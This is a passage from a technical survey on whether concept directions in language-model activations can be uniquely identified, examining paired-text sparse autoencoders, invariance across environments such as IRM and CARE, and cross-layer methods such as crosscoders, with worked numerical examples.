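The SSAE is clearly more repeatable, especially after mixing. But few of these datasets test Proposition 2. Three have a single varying concept, so L is a single number and Proposition 1 already gives the direction up to scale. Even Proposition 1 requires the size of the change to vary. If every pair changed the concept by the same amount, the decoder's constant offset alone could reconstruct all the differences, leaving the decoder's column undetermined.

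The dataset with 135 concepts violates the assumption of linear independence in both propositions. Its phrases, such as "purple toroidal shoe", combine three attributes (shape, colour and object), each with ten possible values, and every contrast between two values of an attribute counts as a concept. If each value adds its own vector to the activation, the 45 contrasts within an attribute are differences of ten vectors, which span at most nine dimensions. All 135 contrasts then span at most 27 dimensions, so they cannot be linearly independent.

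The two remaining datasets have two concepts each. In the one with French and German, each pair changes only one concept, so it doesn't test whether the SSAE can separate simultaneous changes. The language and gender dataset does test this, with equal numbers of pairs that change language, gender and both. But its changes are flips between two values, much like the tie above, and all four double changes that the paper lists match a French masculine word with an English feminine one, such as "Taureau" with "Cow". The size of a flip may vary from word to word in the activations, which would help separate the concepts, but we can't tell from the high MCC whether it does.

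The current version adds a comparison with SAEs on Pythia activations. The SSAE had a higher MCC than every SAE on seven of eight datasets. On the four sets of word pairs it scored between 0.71 and 0.74, but it led the best SAE by only about 0.01, which is smaller than the standard deviation of its scores (at least 0.04). On sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, it scored 0.43, lower than every SAE. A linear probe trained with labels scored 0.98 on sycophancy and also beat the SSAE on the other three datasets that went beyond word pairs.

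These tests mostly give the SSAE the right number of directions, which a researcher with new data wouldn't know. When it had more directions than varying concepts, its MCC on the word pairs fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76.

### Steering with the learned directions

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues took new pairs that differ in one concept, added a learned direction to the first activation, and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the second activation. In their plots, SSAE directions came closer to the target than directions from the autoencoder without a sparsity limit, and decoders with a higher MCC generally steered better. The advantage persisted on new kinds of words. For example, a direction for English to French learned from household objects should also work on professions. This is evidence for the linear encoding, under which the difference vector should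 be the same for every word.

Cosine similarity is a lenient measure, however, because the two activations start out similar. In the translation example, the English and French activations have a cosine of 0.89 before steering. Adding the blend (1.13, 0.57) raises it to 0.98, even though the blend's unwanted effect on formality is close to the worst case. The MCC is also an imperfect guide to steering performance. SSAEs with surplus directions had lower MCCs but higher steering cosines, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the MCC is insufficient for comparing models.

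They also steered Gemma 2 2B as it generated text, using a gender direction learned from contrastive prompts based on professional biographies. Without steering, all three continuations of a sentence about a chief executive entering a boardroom used male pronouns, while at a steering strength of 2, all three used female pronouns.

After "The CEO of the tech startup announced", nine of the twelve steered continuations also had the chief executive leaving the job, while none of the three unsteered ones did. The direction may not contain a concept of resignation, though. Five of the nine begin with "her resignation", a common phrase after "announced", so the model may have produced "her" first and then "resignation" as a likely next word. Some continuations were ungrammatical, such as one in which a physicist "worked late in the laboratory to her most recent project", which suggests that the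 direction promotes the word "her" as well as female characters. It is hard to tell from the output alone whether a direction blends several concepts or represents a single concept that leads to other changes in the text.

### Concepts that always change together

Proposition 2 allows concepts to be correlated, and even to change together in most pairs, but it requires some pairs where each concept changes without the other. If French and formality always change in the same ratio, say two to one, every difference is a multiple of a1 + 0.5 a2, and no method could separate them using these pairs alone. If they always change together but in varying proportions, the differences span the plane of a1 and a2. Both codes are then nonzero in every pair for the true directions and for almost any blend of them, so counting nonzero codes doesn't identify the true directions.

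The failure can also affect only one concept. Suppose some pairs change French alone, but formality never changes without French. The SSAE can then recover a1 correctly but still return a2 plus any multiple of a1 for formality, without using more nonzero codes. The same ambiguity causes absorption in ordinary SAEs, but here a researcher can remove it by adding pairs that change formality alone.

A few such pairs satisfy the theorem but may provide little evidence in practice. If 90% of pairs change both concepts and 5% change each one alone, the true directions need 1.90 nonzero codes per pair on average. Replacing the French code with a blend raises this to 1.95. In a dataset of 100 pairs, only the five that change formality alone need an extra code under the blend. This is a realistic size, since the word-pair datasets contain 100 to 200 pairs.

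### Where the pairs come from

Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs are easy to obtain, for instance by matching sentences from Wikipedia or asking a language model to write contrasting texts. They argue that even two snippets drawn at random from a dataset fit their assumptions, but their experiments used deliberately contrastive pairs.

Random pairs seem unlikely to meet the conditions. If each concept is active in 1% of texts, it will differ in about 2% of random pairs, so the code for the difference between two activations has nearly twice as many nonzero entries as the code for a single activation. Subtraction makes the code sparser only when the texts share most of their active concepts. Graded concepts such as formality are harder still, because Proposition 2 requires pairs that leave formality unchanged, and two random texts almost never have exactly the same formality. A large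 enough random sample will also vary every concept in the corpus, and if there are more than d of these, their columns can't be linearly independent.

Deliberate edits are a better source of sparse changes, but much of the information then comes from the editor's choices. The method can't recover a formality direction if the editor never varies formality, and that direction will also include length if the editor lengthens every text while making it more formal. A language model that writes the pairs may introduce the same problems without anyone noticing. The method doesn't need labels for what changed, but someone must still choose pairs that change different concepts in different combinations.

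Some methods use differences or changes without matched pairs. Cornet et al. (2026), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, treat concepts as differences and extract them by clustering. Across five models for images, text and audio, their concepts scored higher on quality than those of earlier SAE variants and came close to supervised baselines. High-quality concepts can still be blends if the blends are easy to interpret. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) instead uses the order of the text. It builds on other researchers' theorem that concepts are identifiable up to permutation and a separate transformation of each one if the links between them, within and across time steps, are sparse and other conditions hold. The method therefore assumes that few concepts influence each other, rather than that few concepts change.

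Measuring either kind of sparsity in natural text is difficult because it requires counting concepts that nobody has yet identified. A researcher could edit one word of a sentence and count how many SAE features change, but the count would depend on the SAE's dictionary. If the SAE had absorbed "formal" into "formal French", a change in formality would appear as a switch between two features, whereas only one feature would change in the true dictionary.

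## The case for stability across environments

Paired texts reveal a direction only if someone controls which concepts differ within each pair. Comparing whole collections of texts is less demanding because nobody has to match individual texts. Each collection, or environment, contains texts gathered under one condition, such as a genre, a prompt style or a source dataset.

Some researchers use changes in how much each concept varies between environments, which can reveal all the directions at once if the same directions produce the activations everywhere. Others train a predictor for one labelled concept and try to discard any signal whose relation to the label shifts between environments.

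### Why changing variances reveal directions

In an earlier example, only the variance of French differed between news articles and forum posts, and comparing the two covariance matrices was enough to recover a1 and a2. To see why, suppose the concepts are uncorrelated within each environment, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices containing their variances in the two environments. The covariance matrices of the activations are then C₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and C₂ = AD₂Aᵀ, so

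C₂C₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹.

The columns of A are therefore eigenvectors of C₂C₁⁻¹, so multiplying them by this matrix scales each one without changing its direction. Each column's scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is the ratio of the corresponding concept's variances in the two environments. In the example, the ratios are 4 for French and 1 for formality.

This calculation requires at most d concepts, each with a different variance ratio, but it doesn't require labels, sparse activations or non-Gaussian concepts. When two concepts share a ratio, a third environment can separate them if their variances change by different factors there.

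Ratios that differ may still be too close to tell apart. Suppose a model has 4,096 concepts whose ratios are spread evenly between 0.25 and 4. Neighbouring ratios then differ by about 0.0009. With n independent Gaussian samples from each environment, the standard error of a ratio near 1 is about 2/√n. Reducing this error to the size of the gap takes around 5 million samples per environment, and reliable separation would take several times more.

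Two environments also aren't enough to test the assumptions. Any two invertible covariance matrices give a full set of eigenvectors, so the calculation returns d directions even if the concepts are correlated. A third environment provides a check, because C₃C₁⁻¹ should have the same eigenvectors as C₂C₁⁻¹.

### Intervening on one concept at a time

Correlated concepts cause the same error here as in ICA. Suppose again that French influences formality (z2 = 0.5 z1 + 0.87e), and let the variance of French rise from 1 to 4 while this relationship stays the same. The eigenvectors are then a2 and a1 + 0.5 a2. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example and shows how interventions on single concepts solve the problem.

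They assume that each concept is a weighted sum of the concepts that cause it, plus independent noise. A perfect intervention makes a concept independent of its causes but still lets it vary. For example, writers could choose the formality of each text at random, whatever its language. French has no causes in this example, so changing its variance counts as a perfect intervention on it.

The method compares the inverses of the covariance matrices, and three environments are enough for two concepts. For ordinary texts, the covariance matrix is [[1.96, 0.88], [0.88, 0.64]]. Raising the variance of French to 4 changes the inverse of this matrix by −0.75 times

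[[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 0.5625]].

Both rows are multiples of (1, −0.75), the reading direction for French. In the third environment, where writers choose formality at random, the inverse covariance matrix is [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]. Subtracting the matrix above leaves [[0, 0], [0, 1.5625]], while subtracting any other multiple of it would leave two independent rows. The nonzero row points along (0, 1), which is the reading direction for formality up to length. Inverting the matrix of reading directions gives a1 and a2, again up to length.

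Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each concept, together with data from ordinary conditions, is always enough to identify the directions. If even one concept lacks an intervention, several sets of directions can fit the data. The researcher doesn't need to know which concept each environment targets, because the method infers it. Soft interventions, which change how a concept depends on its causes without removing the dependence, are guaranteed to reveal only which concepts influence which, directly or indirectly, and not the directions themselves.

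The proof covers at most d concepts, where d is the number of dimensions. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result to more concepts than dimensions. It uses statistics of higher order than the covariance, and these carry no information when the concepts are Gaussian.

For a language model, one intervention per concept could mean thousands of environments, each changing a single concept, but a new genre or prompt style usually changes many at once. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows an intervention to affect several concepts, but assumes it sets each one to a constant value. That assumption might hold for a corpus written entirely in French, but not for one that is only more formal than usual.

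The amount of data needed could be another obstacle. In simulations with five concepts and ten observed variables, Squires and colleagues used between 2,500 and 250,000 samples, and their estimates improved with sample size. When they based the simulation on gene-expression data, where the effects were weaker, they used between 1 million and 100 million samples.

### Looking for a predictor that doesn't change

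A researcher with labels for one concept can try the less ambitious task of finding signals that have the same relation to the label in every environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a target and a list of measured variables that might cause it. Given the values of all its direct causes, the target should have the same distribution in every environment, provided that no environment intervenes on the target itself. Their method tests every subset of the variables for this property and returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

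If the test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the method returns only true causes, though it may miss some. With a single environment, the empty set has the required property, so the method usually returns no variables. Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find all the direct causes if, for example, there is a suitable intervention on each variable other than the target. In some cases, one intervention on the right variable is enough.

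The method isn't well suited to activations, because it selects from variables that someone has already defined. Each entry of an activation usually mixes many concepts, and 4,096 entries have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ subsets. One could apply the method to the features of an SAE, but then the SAE would already have determined the directions.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) try to learn the variables as well. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one environment and 90% in another stand in green pastures. The background then helps predict "cow" to a different degree in each environment, whereas the animal's shape should be equally informative in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Among these representations,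 it selects the one with the lowest prediction error.

In their numerical example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Y is X1 plus noise, and X2 is Y plus noise with variance 1. X1 and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. Predicting Y from X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Using both variables is more accurate, but the best weights on X1 and X2 change from 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment to 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The invariant solution therefore uses X1 and ignores X2, although X2 is the better predictor in these data.

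Searching for such a representation directly is hard because checking each candidate requires finding the best classifier in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the prediction by a number fixed at 1 and calculates how fast the error in each environment would change if that number changed. Training penalises the squares of these rates, which are all zero when scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment.

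With labels for French, IRM could at best return the reading direction (1, −0.75). It would not return the writing direction, or any direction for formality. Converting the reading direction with the formula from Haufe and colleagues would give different writing directions in environments where the correlation between French and formality differed.

### Why a few environments are not enough

Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for linear predictors, each environment contributes one equation. With m environments and d input dimensions, the solutions generally form a space of at least d − m dimensions. For two environments and an activation with 4,096 entries, that space would have at least 4,094 dimensions, and IRM would choose among the solutions by their prediction error.

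Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this choice goes wrong. Their model has invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose average for each label depends on the environment. They prove that the best linear solution uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more environments than environmental features.

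For example, let formality and length be environmental features with variance 1. In news articles, French texts average 1 for formality and 0.2 for length, and other texts average −1 and −0.2. In forum posts, French texts average 0.2 and 1, with the signs again reversed for other texts. Neither feature has a stable relation to French, but their sum does, because it averages 1.2 for French texts in both environments. A predictor that uses the sum meets IRM's requirement and makes fewer errors than one that ignores it. If French texts averaged 1 for both features in a third environment, the sum would average 2 there, which would rule out this predictor. With a third environmental feature, however, some combination could again appear stable.

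Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with too few environments, a predictor based only on environmental features can meet IRM's requirement. If those features are informative enough, it also outperforms the correct predictor on the training environments. Nonlinear predictors are even harder to rule out, because one can match the invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and still behave like an ordinary, unstable predictor in a sufficiently different environment.

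Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. IRMv1 was also extremely sensitive to which samples the data contained.

### Shared and environment-specific directions

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, question whether a single stable direction is the right goal. A direction may fail in a new environment because it picked up a correlated concept, or because the model encodes the concept differently there. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), learns one direction shared by all environments and a residual direction for each. Every direction has length 1, and the residuals are perpendicular to the shared direction.

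CARE can predict the label from the dot product of the activation with the shared direction alone. If the environment is known, it can add the activation's dot product with that environment's residual. The joint loss measures the error of this combined prediction. An optional environment signal loss measures how well each residual predicts the label by itself, which discourages residuals that carry no information. Another optional term penalises differences between environments in the shared direction's error, using either the gap between the worst environment and the average, the variance, or the IRM penalty.

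The hardest test concerns subject–verb agreement. The label is the subject's number, singular or plural. One environment has simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and the other has subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95% of singular subjects were simple and 95% of plural subjects had a relative clause, so a classifier could score 95% just by detecting the clause. Karlekar and colleagues then tested each method on data with the same correlation, no correlation, and the reverse correlation. These are the results for layer 10 of GPT-2.

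| Method | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| IRM | 92.5% | 57.0% | 20.6% |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 99.7% | 92.0% | 85.9% |

The difference of means scored almost exactly as a pure clause detector would (95%, 50% and 5%), although it worked better than CARE for steering. IRM barely improved on logistic regression, as the theory would suggest with only two environments if relative clauses change more than one feature of the activation.

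In the toxicity test, the environments are the groups that statements are about. In the training data, 65% of statements were about LGBTQ people, and 5% were about each of seven other groups. On an even mix of the eight groups, the shared direction in Ministral-3B scored 83.1%, against 77.3% for the best baseline. In layer 9 of GPT-2, the shared direction scored 61.5% alone and 68.0% with the residuals added, compared with 62.7% for logistic regression. In layer 11, it scored 70.2% alone, compared with 63.0% for logistic regression. Each test set had only 120 statements, so the lead in Ministral-3B corresponds to about seven statements.

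Karlekar and colleagues also tested five groups that were absent from training: Jewish, Latino, Muslim and Native American people, and people with mental disabilities. No residual exists for a new group, so CARE must rely on the shared direction. CARE had the highest average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer, and came first in 11 of the 15 comparisons. On a new dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, the shared direction for refusal in Gemma-2B scored 79.7%, against 66.5% for the best baseline. In Qwen2.5-7B, it led by only three or four points.

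### Does CARE find the right direction?

The shared direction often transfers better than the alternatives, but these accuracies don't establish that it is the true direction, since many directions could produce similar ones. Karlekar and colleagues address recovery of the true direction in Proposition F.1, which assumes that activations in environment j equal v* + γvⱼ plus noise when the concept is present, and −(v* + γvⱼ) plus noise when it is absent. The two cases are equally common in every environment, and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. The vectors v* and vⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors, and γ is greater than 1.

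Some weighted sum of the residuals vⱼ, with weights that add up to 1, must also be zero. Otherwise, the residuals could have a component in common, and it would be unclear whether that component belonged to the shared direction. Under these assumptions, and with suitable weights on the joint and environment signal losses, CARE recovers v* and every vⱼ exactly.

With two environments, the balance condition forces the residuals to be exact opposites. For instance, if v* = (1, 0), v1 = (0, 1), v2 = (0, −1) and γ = 2, the two environments have directions (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), so averaging the directions would work as well as CARE.

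The proposition also leaves out the difficulty that the subject–verb test was designed to create. It requires balanced labels in each environment, but 95% of the simple subjects in training were singular. It requires both environments to have the same average activation, so a relative clause has no separate effect that a classifier could mistake for a plural subject.

Karlekar and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a semi-synthetic test, in which they chose the directions themselves and used real GPT-2 activations as noise. They trained with a strong correlation between label and environment, then reversed it. To test whether the residuals mattered, they gave each example the other environment's residual and measured the change in accuracy. The swap had almost no effect when only the shared direction carried the concept. Accuracy fell modestly when the residuals carried it too,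 and fell a lot when the two environments had conflicting directions.

In the case with conflicting directions, the best single-direction method scored 57.7%, while CARE with the variance penalty scored 96.4%. But where only the shared direction mattered, ordinary logistic regression scored 99.7%, as high as any version of CARE. A method can score this high without exactly matching the true direction, so the angle between the learned and true directions, which were known, would have been a better measure of recovery.

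A test with incorrect environment labels raises a more serious question about whether the results depend on comparing environments. Karlekar and colleagues flipped a random share of these labels in the subject–verb training data, separately for each combination of number and sentence type. When they flipped half, the two supposed environments contained the same mix of sentences, so comparing them could no longer show which signals were stable. The method from Peters and colleagues would typically have returned nothing. Yet on the reversed test, the shared direction in GPT-2 scored 88.0% with half the labels flipped and 83.5% with correct labels. In Ministral-3B, the corresponding scores were 75.0% and 77.6%.

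Karlekar and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared direction is robust to wrong labels. It also means that information about the environments cannot explain most of CARE's advantage over logistic regression in this test. Something else in the training must favour number over relative clauses, perhaps the fixed lengths of the vectors or the division into two perpendicular parts. Until the cause is known, CARE's high accuracy is weak evidence that stability across environments identifies the right direction.

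The explicit penalties for instability had mixed effects. On average across ten combinations of task, model and layer, the penalty on the worst environment raised the shared direction's validation accuracy from 84.5% to about 89%, while the IRM penalty lowered it to about 71%.

### When the encoding changes

The covariance method assumes that A is the same in every environment. Suppose instead that the network represents French along (1, 0) in news articles but along (0.8, −0.6) in forum posts, with everything else as before. The eigenvectors of C₂C₁⁻¹ are then approximately (0.74, −0.67) and (0.85, 0.53). The second is 21 degrees from a2, the direction for formality, even though that direction is the same in both environments.

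It is hard to tell from the data whether an encoding has changed. Suppose the average activations of French and other texts differ by (1.3, 0.4) in one environment and by (0.7, −0.4) in another. The model may encode French along different vectors in the two environments, or it may encode French along a1 in both, with French texts more formal than others in the first and less formal in the second. The averages fit both explanations, but paired texts with the same formality could distinguish them.

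Conversely, the difference of means can be stable and still mix concepts. For instance, it would mix language with formality if French texts were more formal by the same amount in every environment. Adding similar environments would make this direction look more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

CARE's results on real activations provide only limited evidence that models encode a concept differently in each environment. If they do, adding the correct residual should improve on the shared direction. Adding it raised accuracy by only 1.4 points on the reversed subject–verb test in layer 10 of GPT-2. In Ministral-3B, it lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 6.1%, close to the 5% expected from a clause detector. The residuals there apparently captured the environment instead of the subject's number.

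The improvement from 61.5% to 68.0% on toxicity in GPT-2 is more promising, but it may have a cause other than GPT-2 encoding toxicity differently for each group. If the groups have different average activations, each residual's dot product with its group's average adds a constant to that group's predictions. The residuals could then help by giving each group its own threshold. A researcher could check this by fitting a separate threshold for each group along the shared direction and measuring how much the residuals improve on that.

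## The case for consistency across layers

Comparing environments means changing the texts while studying one layer. A researcher can also keep the texts fixed and compare layers. A model that represents formality at layer 8 may well still represent it at layer 12, and the layers in between determine how the two vectors are related. The cross-layer proposal of Venkatesh and Kurapath, in version 1 of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, was that a concept's vectors at neighbouring layers approximately satisfy

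v_l = W_l v_(l−1),

where W_l is a known or estimated matrix. They argued that the resulting "overdetermined system" would rule out the alternatives. As the chain rule showed, steering results can't supply the missing information, so a researcher has to use the activations.

### Counting the constraints

Consistency between neighbouring layers gives fewer equations than unknowns, so the system is not overdetermined. With L layers and d unknown vector entries per layer, there are L × d unknowns. Each of the L − 1 pairs of neighbouring layers contributes d equations, for a total of (L − 1) × d. For eight layers and d = 4,096, that is 28,672 equations for 32,768 unknowns. The difference is 4,096, the number of unknowns in a single layer.

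One can pick any vector at the first layer, multiply it by each W in turn, and satisfy every equation. In the two-concept example, suppose the next layer doubles the strength of French and leaves formality alone. Then

W = [[2, −0.75], [0, 1]],

which maps a1 = (1, 0) to (2, 0) and a2 = (0.6, 0.8) to itself. It also maps the blend (1.13, 0.57) to (1.84, 0.57), and these two blends satisfy the relation just as well as the true directions do.

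Even when W is estimated from activations, the relation between layers doesn't identify the latent directions by itself. If the activations at two layers are A1z and A2z, the matrix that maps the first to the second is W = A2A1⁻¹. For any invertible M, replacing z with Mz, A1 with A1M⁻¹ and A2 with A2M⁻¹ leaves the activations and W unchanged.

### Concepts that keep their direction

The directions can be identified under the stronger assumption that each concept points the same way at both layers and only its strength changes, by a factor g called the gain. Then Wa1 = g1a1 and Wa2 = g2a2, so the writing directions are eigenvectors of W. In the example, W has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). This assumption rules out the blend, because W turns it from 27 degrees above the horizontal axis to 17 degrees.

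This resembles the comparison of variances across environments, except that every token passes through both layers, so a researcher can estimate W by regressing the later activations on the earlier ones. If the relation is linear, the regression gives the same W whether or not the concepts are correlated. When French and formality had a correlation of 0.5, both ICA and the variance comparison returned a1 + 0.5 a2, but the eigenvectors of W are still a1 and a2. The calculation also works for Gaussian concepts that are active on every token, although it allows at most d concepts.

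Cross-layer consistency, like the variance comparison, fails to separate two concepts that change by the same factor. This is a serious problem in a transformer because each layer adds its output to the existing activation, so any concept that a layer leaves unchanged has a gain of exactly 1. If a layer leaves 3,000 concepts unchanged, we can't use W to distinguish their directions from blends of them. Using several layers helps because two concepts can be separated if their gains differ at even one layer.

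Layers also compute some concepts from others. Suppose the layer doubles French, as before, but also raises formality by half the original value of French. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2 is now a1 + 0.5 a2. This is the same wrong answer as before, but it comes from the network's computation instead of a correlation in the texts.

Concepts may not keep the same direction across layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a sparse dictionary on all the layers of an 18-layer model at once. Most features' directions were much more stable than chance, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong. They also compared the activations before a feedforward block with the block's output. Features present in both had only weakly similar directions on average, which suggests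 that these blocks pass on many features along a different axis.

Even moderate drift can make the eigenvector method fail. Suppose formality keeps its direction and gain of 1, while French turns 37 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The eigenvectors of W are then a2 and (0.32, −0.95), and the second is 72 degrees from the French direction at either layer.

### Checking one layer against another

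Researchers could instead estimate a concept's vector separately at each layer and test whether W maps one estimate to the other. How much a successful test proves depends on how they made the estimates.

Suppose researchers estimate a direction for French at each layer by subtracting the average activation on other texts from the average on French texts. If they use the same texts at both layers, and a linear map W relates the layers, then W will always map the first estimate to the second, even if both mix French with formality. Using different texts at each layer makes the test more informative. If French texts were more formal than the others only in the first sample, the estimate there might be (1.3, 0.4). W would then predict (2.3, 0.4) at the next layer, 10 degrees from the (2, 0) that a balanced sample would give. But if both samples had the same bias, the estimates would agree and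 the test would not detect it.

The test can expose some wrong methods. With uncorrelated concepts, principal component analysis (PCA) finds a first axis at 27 degrees. W maps that axis to 17 degrees, but PCA on the next layer finds a first axis at 7 degrees, so PCA fails the test. ICA passes even when correlated concepts cause it to return wrong directions. It returns a1 + 0.5 a2 at the first layer and 2a1 + 0.5 a2 at the second, and W maps the first exactly to the second.

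Real layers are nonlinear, so the best W changes from token to token. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) replaces W with the network itself. The method rebuilds one layer's activation from a set of features, runs the network's next layer on it, and compares the output with what the same features predict for that next layer. Part of the discrepancy arises because several features feed the same neuron, so the effect of one depends on the others. In a 33-million-parameter language model, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the features' combined input to a neuron.

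Adding a penalty on these interactions during training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This is evidence against uniqueness, because both dictionaries had to reconstruct the activations at 17 points in the network and did so about equally well, even though their features interact with the neurons quite differently.

### Layers as views of the same concepts

The closest identifiability theorem comes from brain imaging. Richard, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Independent Component Analysis for Multi-Subject Neuroimaging*, consider several people who receive the same stimulus. Each person's recording is a separate view of shared components s:

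x_i = A_i(s + n_i).

Each view has its own invertible mixing matrix A_i and its own noise n_i. The components are independent, and the noise is Gaussian and independent across components and views. With at least three views, every A_i is identifiable up to sign and permutation, as long as no two Gaussian components have the same noise variance in every view. Ordinary ICA, by contrast, allows only one Gaussian component.

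A short calculation shows how noise can help. Let C12 be the covariance between views 1 and 2. Their noises are independent, so C12 equals A1A2ᵀ and contains no noise. Three such matrices combine to give

C12C32⁻¹C31 = A1A1ᵀ,

which is the covariance view 1 would have without noise. Its actual covariance is C11 = A1(I + Σ1)A1ᵀ, where Σ1 is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. Multiplying C11 by the inverse of A1A1ᵀ gives A1(I + Σ1)A1⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the columns of A1. In the two-concept example, with a noise variance of 1 for French and 0.5 for formality, the product is [[2, −0.375], [0, 1.5]], and its eigenvectors are a1 and a2.

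If the two noise variances are equal in every view, rotating the two concepts leaves all the covariances unchanged. Near-ties also cause problems in practice. Richard and colleagues show that when two eigenvalues in multiset canonical correlation analysis, a standard method, are close, a small error in the covariances can make the method mix components completely. They add a step that finds a single set of axes to fit all the views, which largely solves the problem in their simulation with two components. A language model with thousands of concepts would have many more near-ties.

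Layers violate a more basic condition, because each layer computes its activation from the previous one and so inherits that layer's noise. In the extreme case where every layer is an invertible linear function of the one before, all layers have identical noise once we undo the mixing. The combination C12C32⁻¹C31 then equals C11, and the final product is the identity matrix. Every direction is an eigenvector of the identity matrix, so using three layers would reveal no more about the latent directions than using one.

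Attention brings in information from other tokens, so real layers are not exact copies in this sense. If each layer added fresh noise to each concept, a similar calculation could recover the directions, as long as the noise grew at a different relative rate for each concept. But the additions would also have to be independent across concepts, and they aren't when a layer computes formality from French. Two separately trained models reading the same text would be more plausible views, since neither computes its activations from the other's.

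The theorem also requires every component to be present in every view, but some concepts emerge in later layers. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probes' average score on positive examples rose most sharply at layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity.

Pandeva and Forré (2022), in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources*, allow some components to be shared by all views and others to appear in only one. They prove that two views are enough to identify the mixing matrices and the number of shared components, if all components are independent and non-Gaussian. However, a concept that exists only from layer 14 onwards fits neither category when earlier layers are also compared, because it appears in several layers but not all. The proof also assumes independence,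 as single-view ICA does, so it doesn't help with correlated concepts.

### One set of features for several layers

Crosscoders adapt sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to several layers. Lindsey and colleagues introduced them because a concept that persists through many layers would otherwise appear as a separate feature in each layer's SAE, and because several layers might build a concept jointly, so that no single layer contains all of it.

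A crosscoder computes one list of feature values for each token and uses it to rebuild every layer:

z = ReLU(E1h1 + … + ELhL + b), and h_l ≈ D_l z + c_l.

E_l and D_l are the encoder and decoder matrices for layer l, and b and c_l are constant offsets. Training minimises the total squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's value by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors. According to Lindsey and colleagues, earlier work by Yun and colleagues treated a feature as the same across layers if it kept the same direction. A crosscoder instead treats it as the same if it is active on the same inputs, so its direction can change between layers.

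This flexibility also removes the condition that made the eigenvector method work. Only sparsity is left to rule out blends, so crosscoders have the same problems as sparse coding, such as absorption.

However, extra layers can make the sparse coding problem easier. If a1 and a2 have a cosine similarity of 0.6 at one layer and 0 at another, and all four vectors have length 1, the combined vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.3. If the largest overlap in a whole dictionary fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in this way, the coherence guarantee would cover two active concepts instead of one. But if the second layer were a linear function of the first, two codes that produced the same activation at the first layer would also produce the same activation at the second.

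In the 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, though it needed about twice as much compute to match their loss. Its lower loss at the same number of features shows that the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. We would expect some redundancy anyway because the network adds each layer's output to the existing activation, and we can't tell from this redundancy which features are correct.

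A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, is meant to explain how features influence one another. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the output of the feedforward block there and in all later layers. *Circuit Tracing* uses these predictions to build a replacement for an 18-layer language model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the transcoder's output fully replaced the original activations, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. The replacement can match the original exactly on a given prompt, but only if the attention patterns and normalisation statistics are frozen and error corrections are added at each layer.

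Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate concepts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small Boolean network whose computation is known. The transcoder represented a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations but still matched the network's behaviour.

The sparsity penalty that Barez and colleagues describe helps explain why. It depends on the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers counts as having length 2, whereas four separate features of length 1 have a combined length of 4. Suppose a model uses French to compute formality at layer 4, then uses formality at layer 8 to choose a polite pronoun. A transcoder might reduce the penalty by having the French feature write directly to layer 8, and never learn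 a formality direction.

### How many layers does a feature depend on?

A crosscoder assigns every feature a decoder vector at each layer, but the feature need not use information from all of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured features' decoder vectors and their use of information across eight middle layers of four language models. Their first measure, norm coherence, is the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors divided by the length of the longest. It is 1 if the feature writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight.

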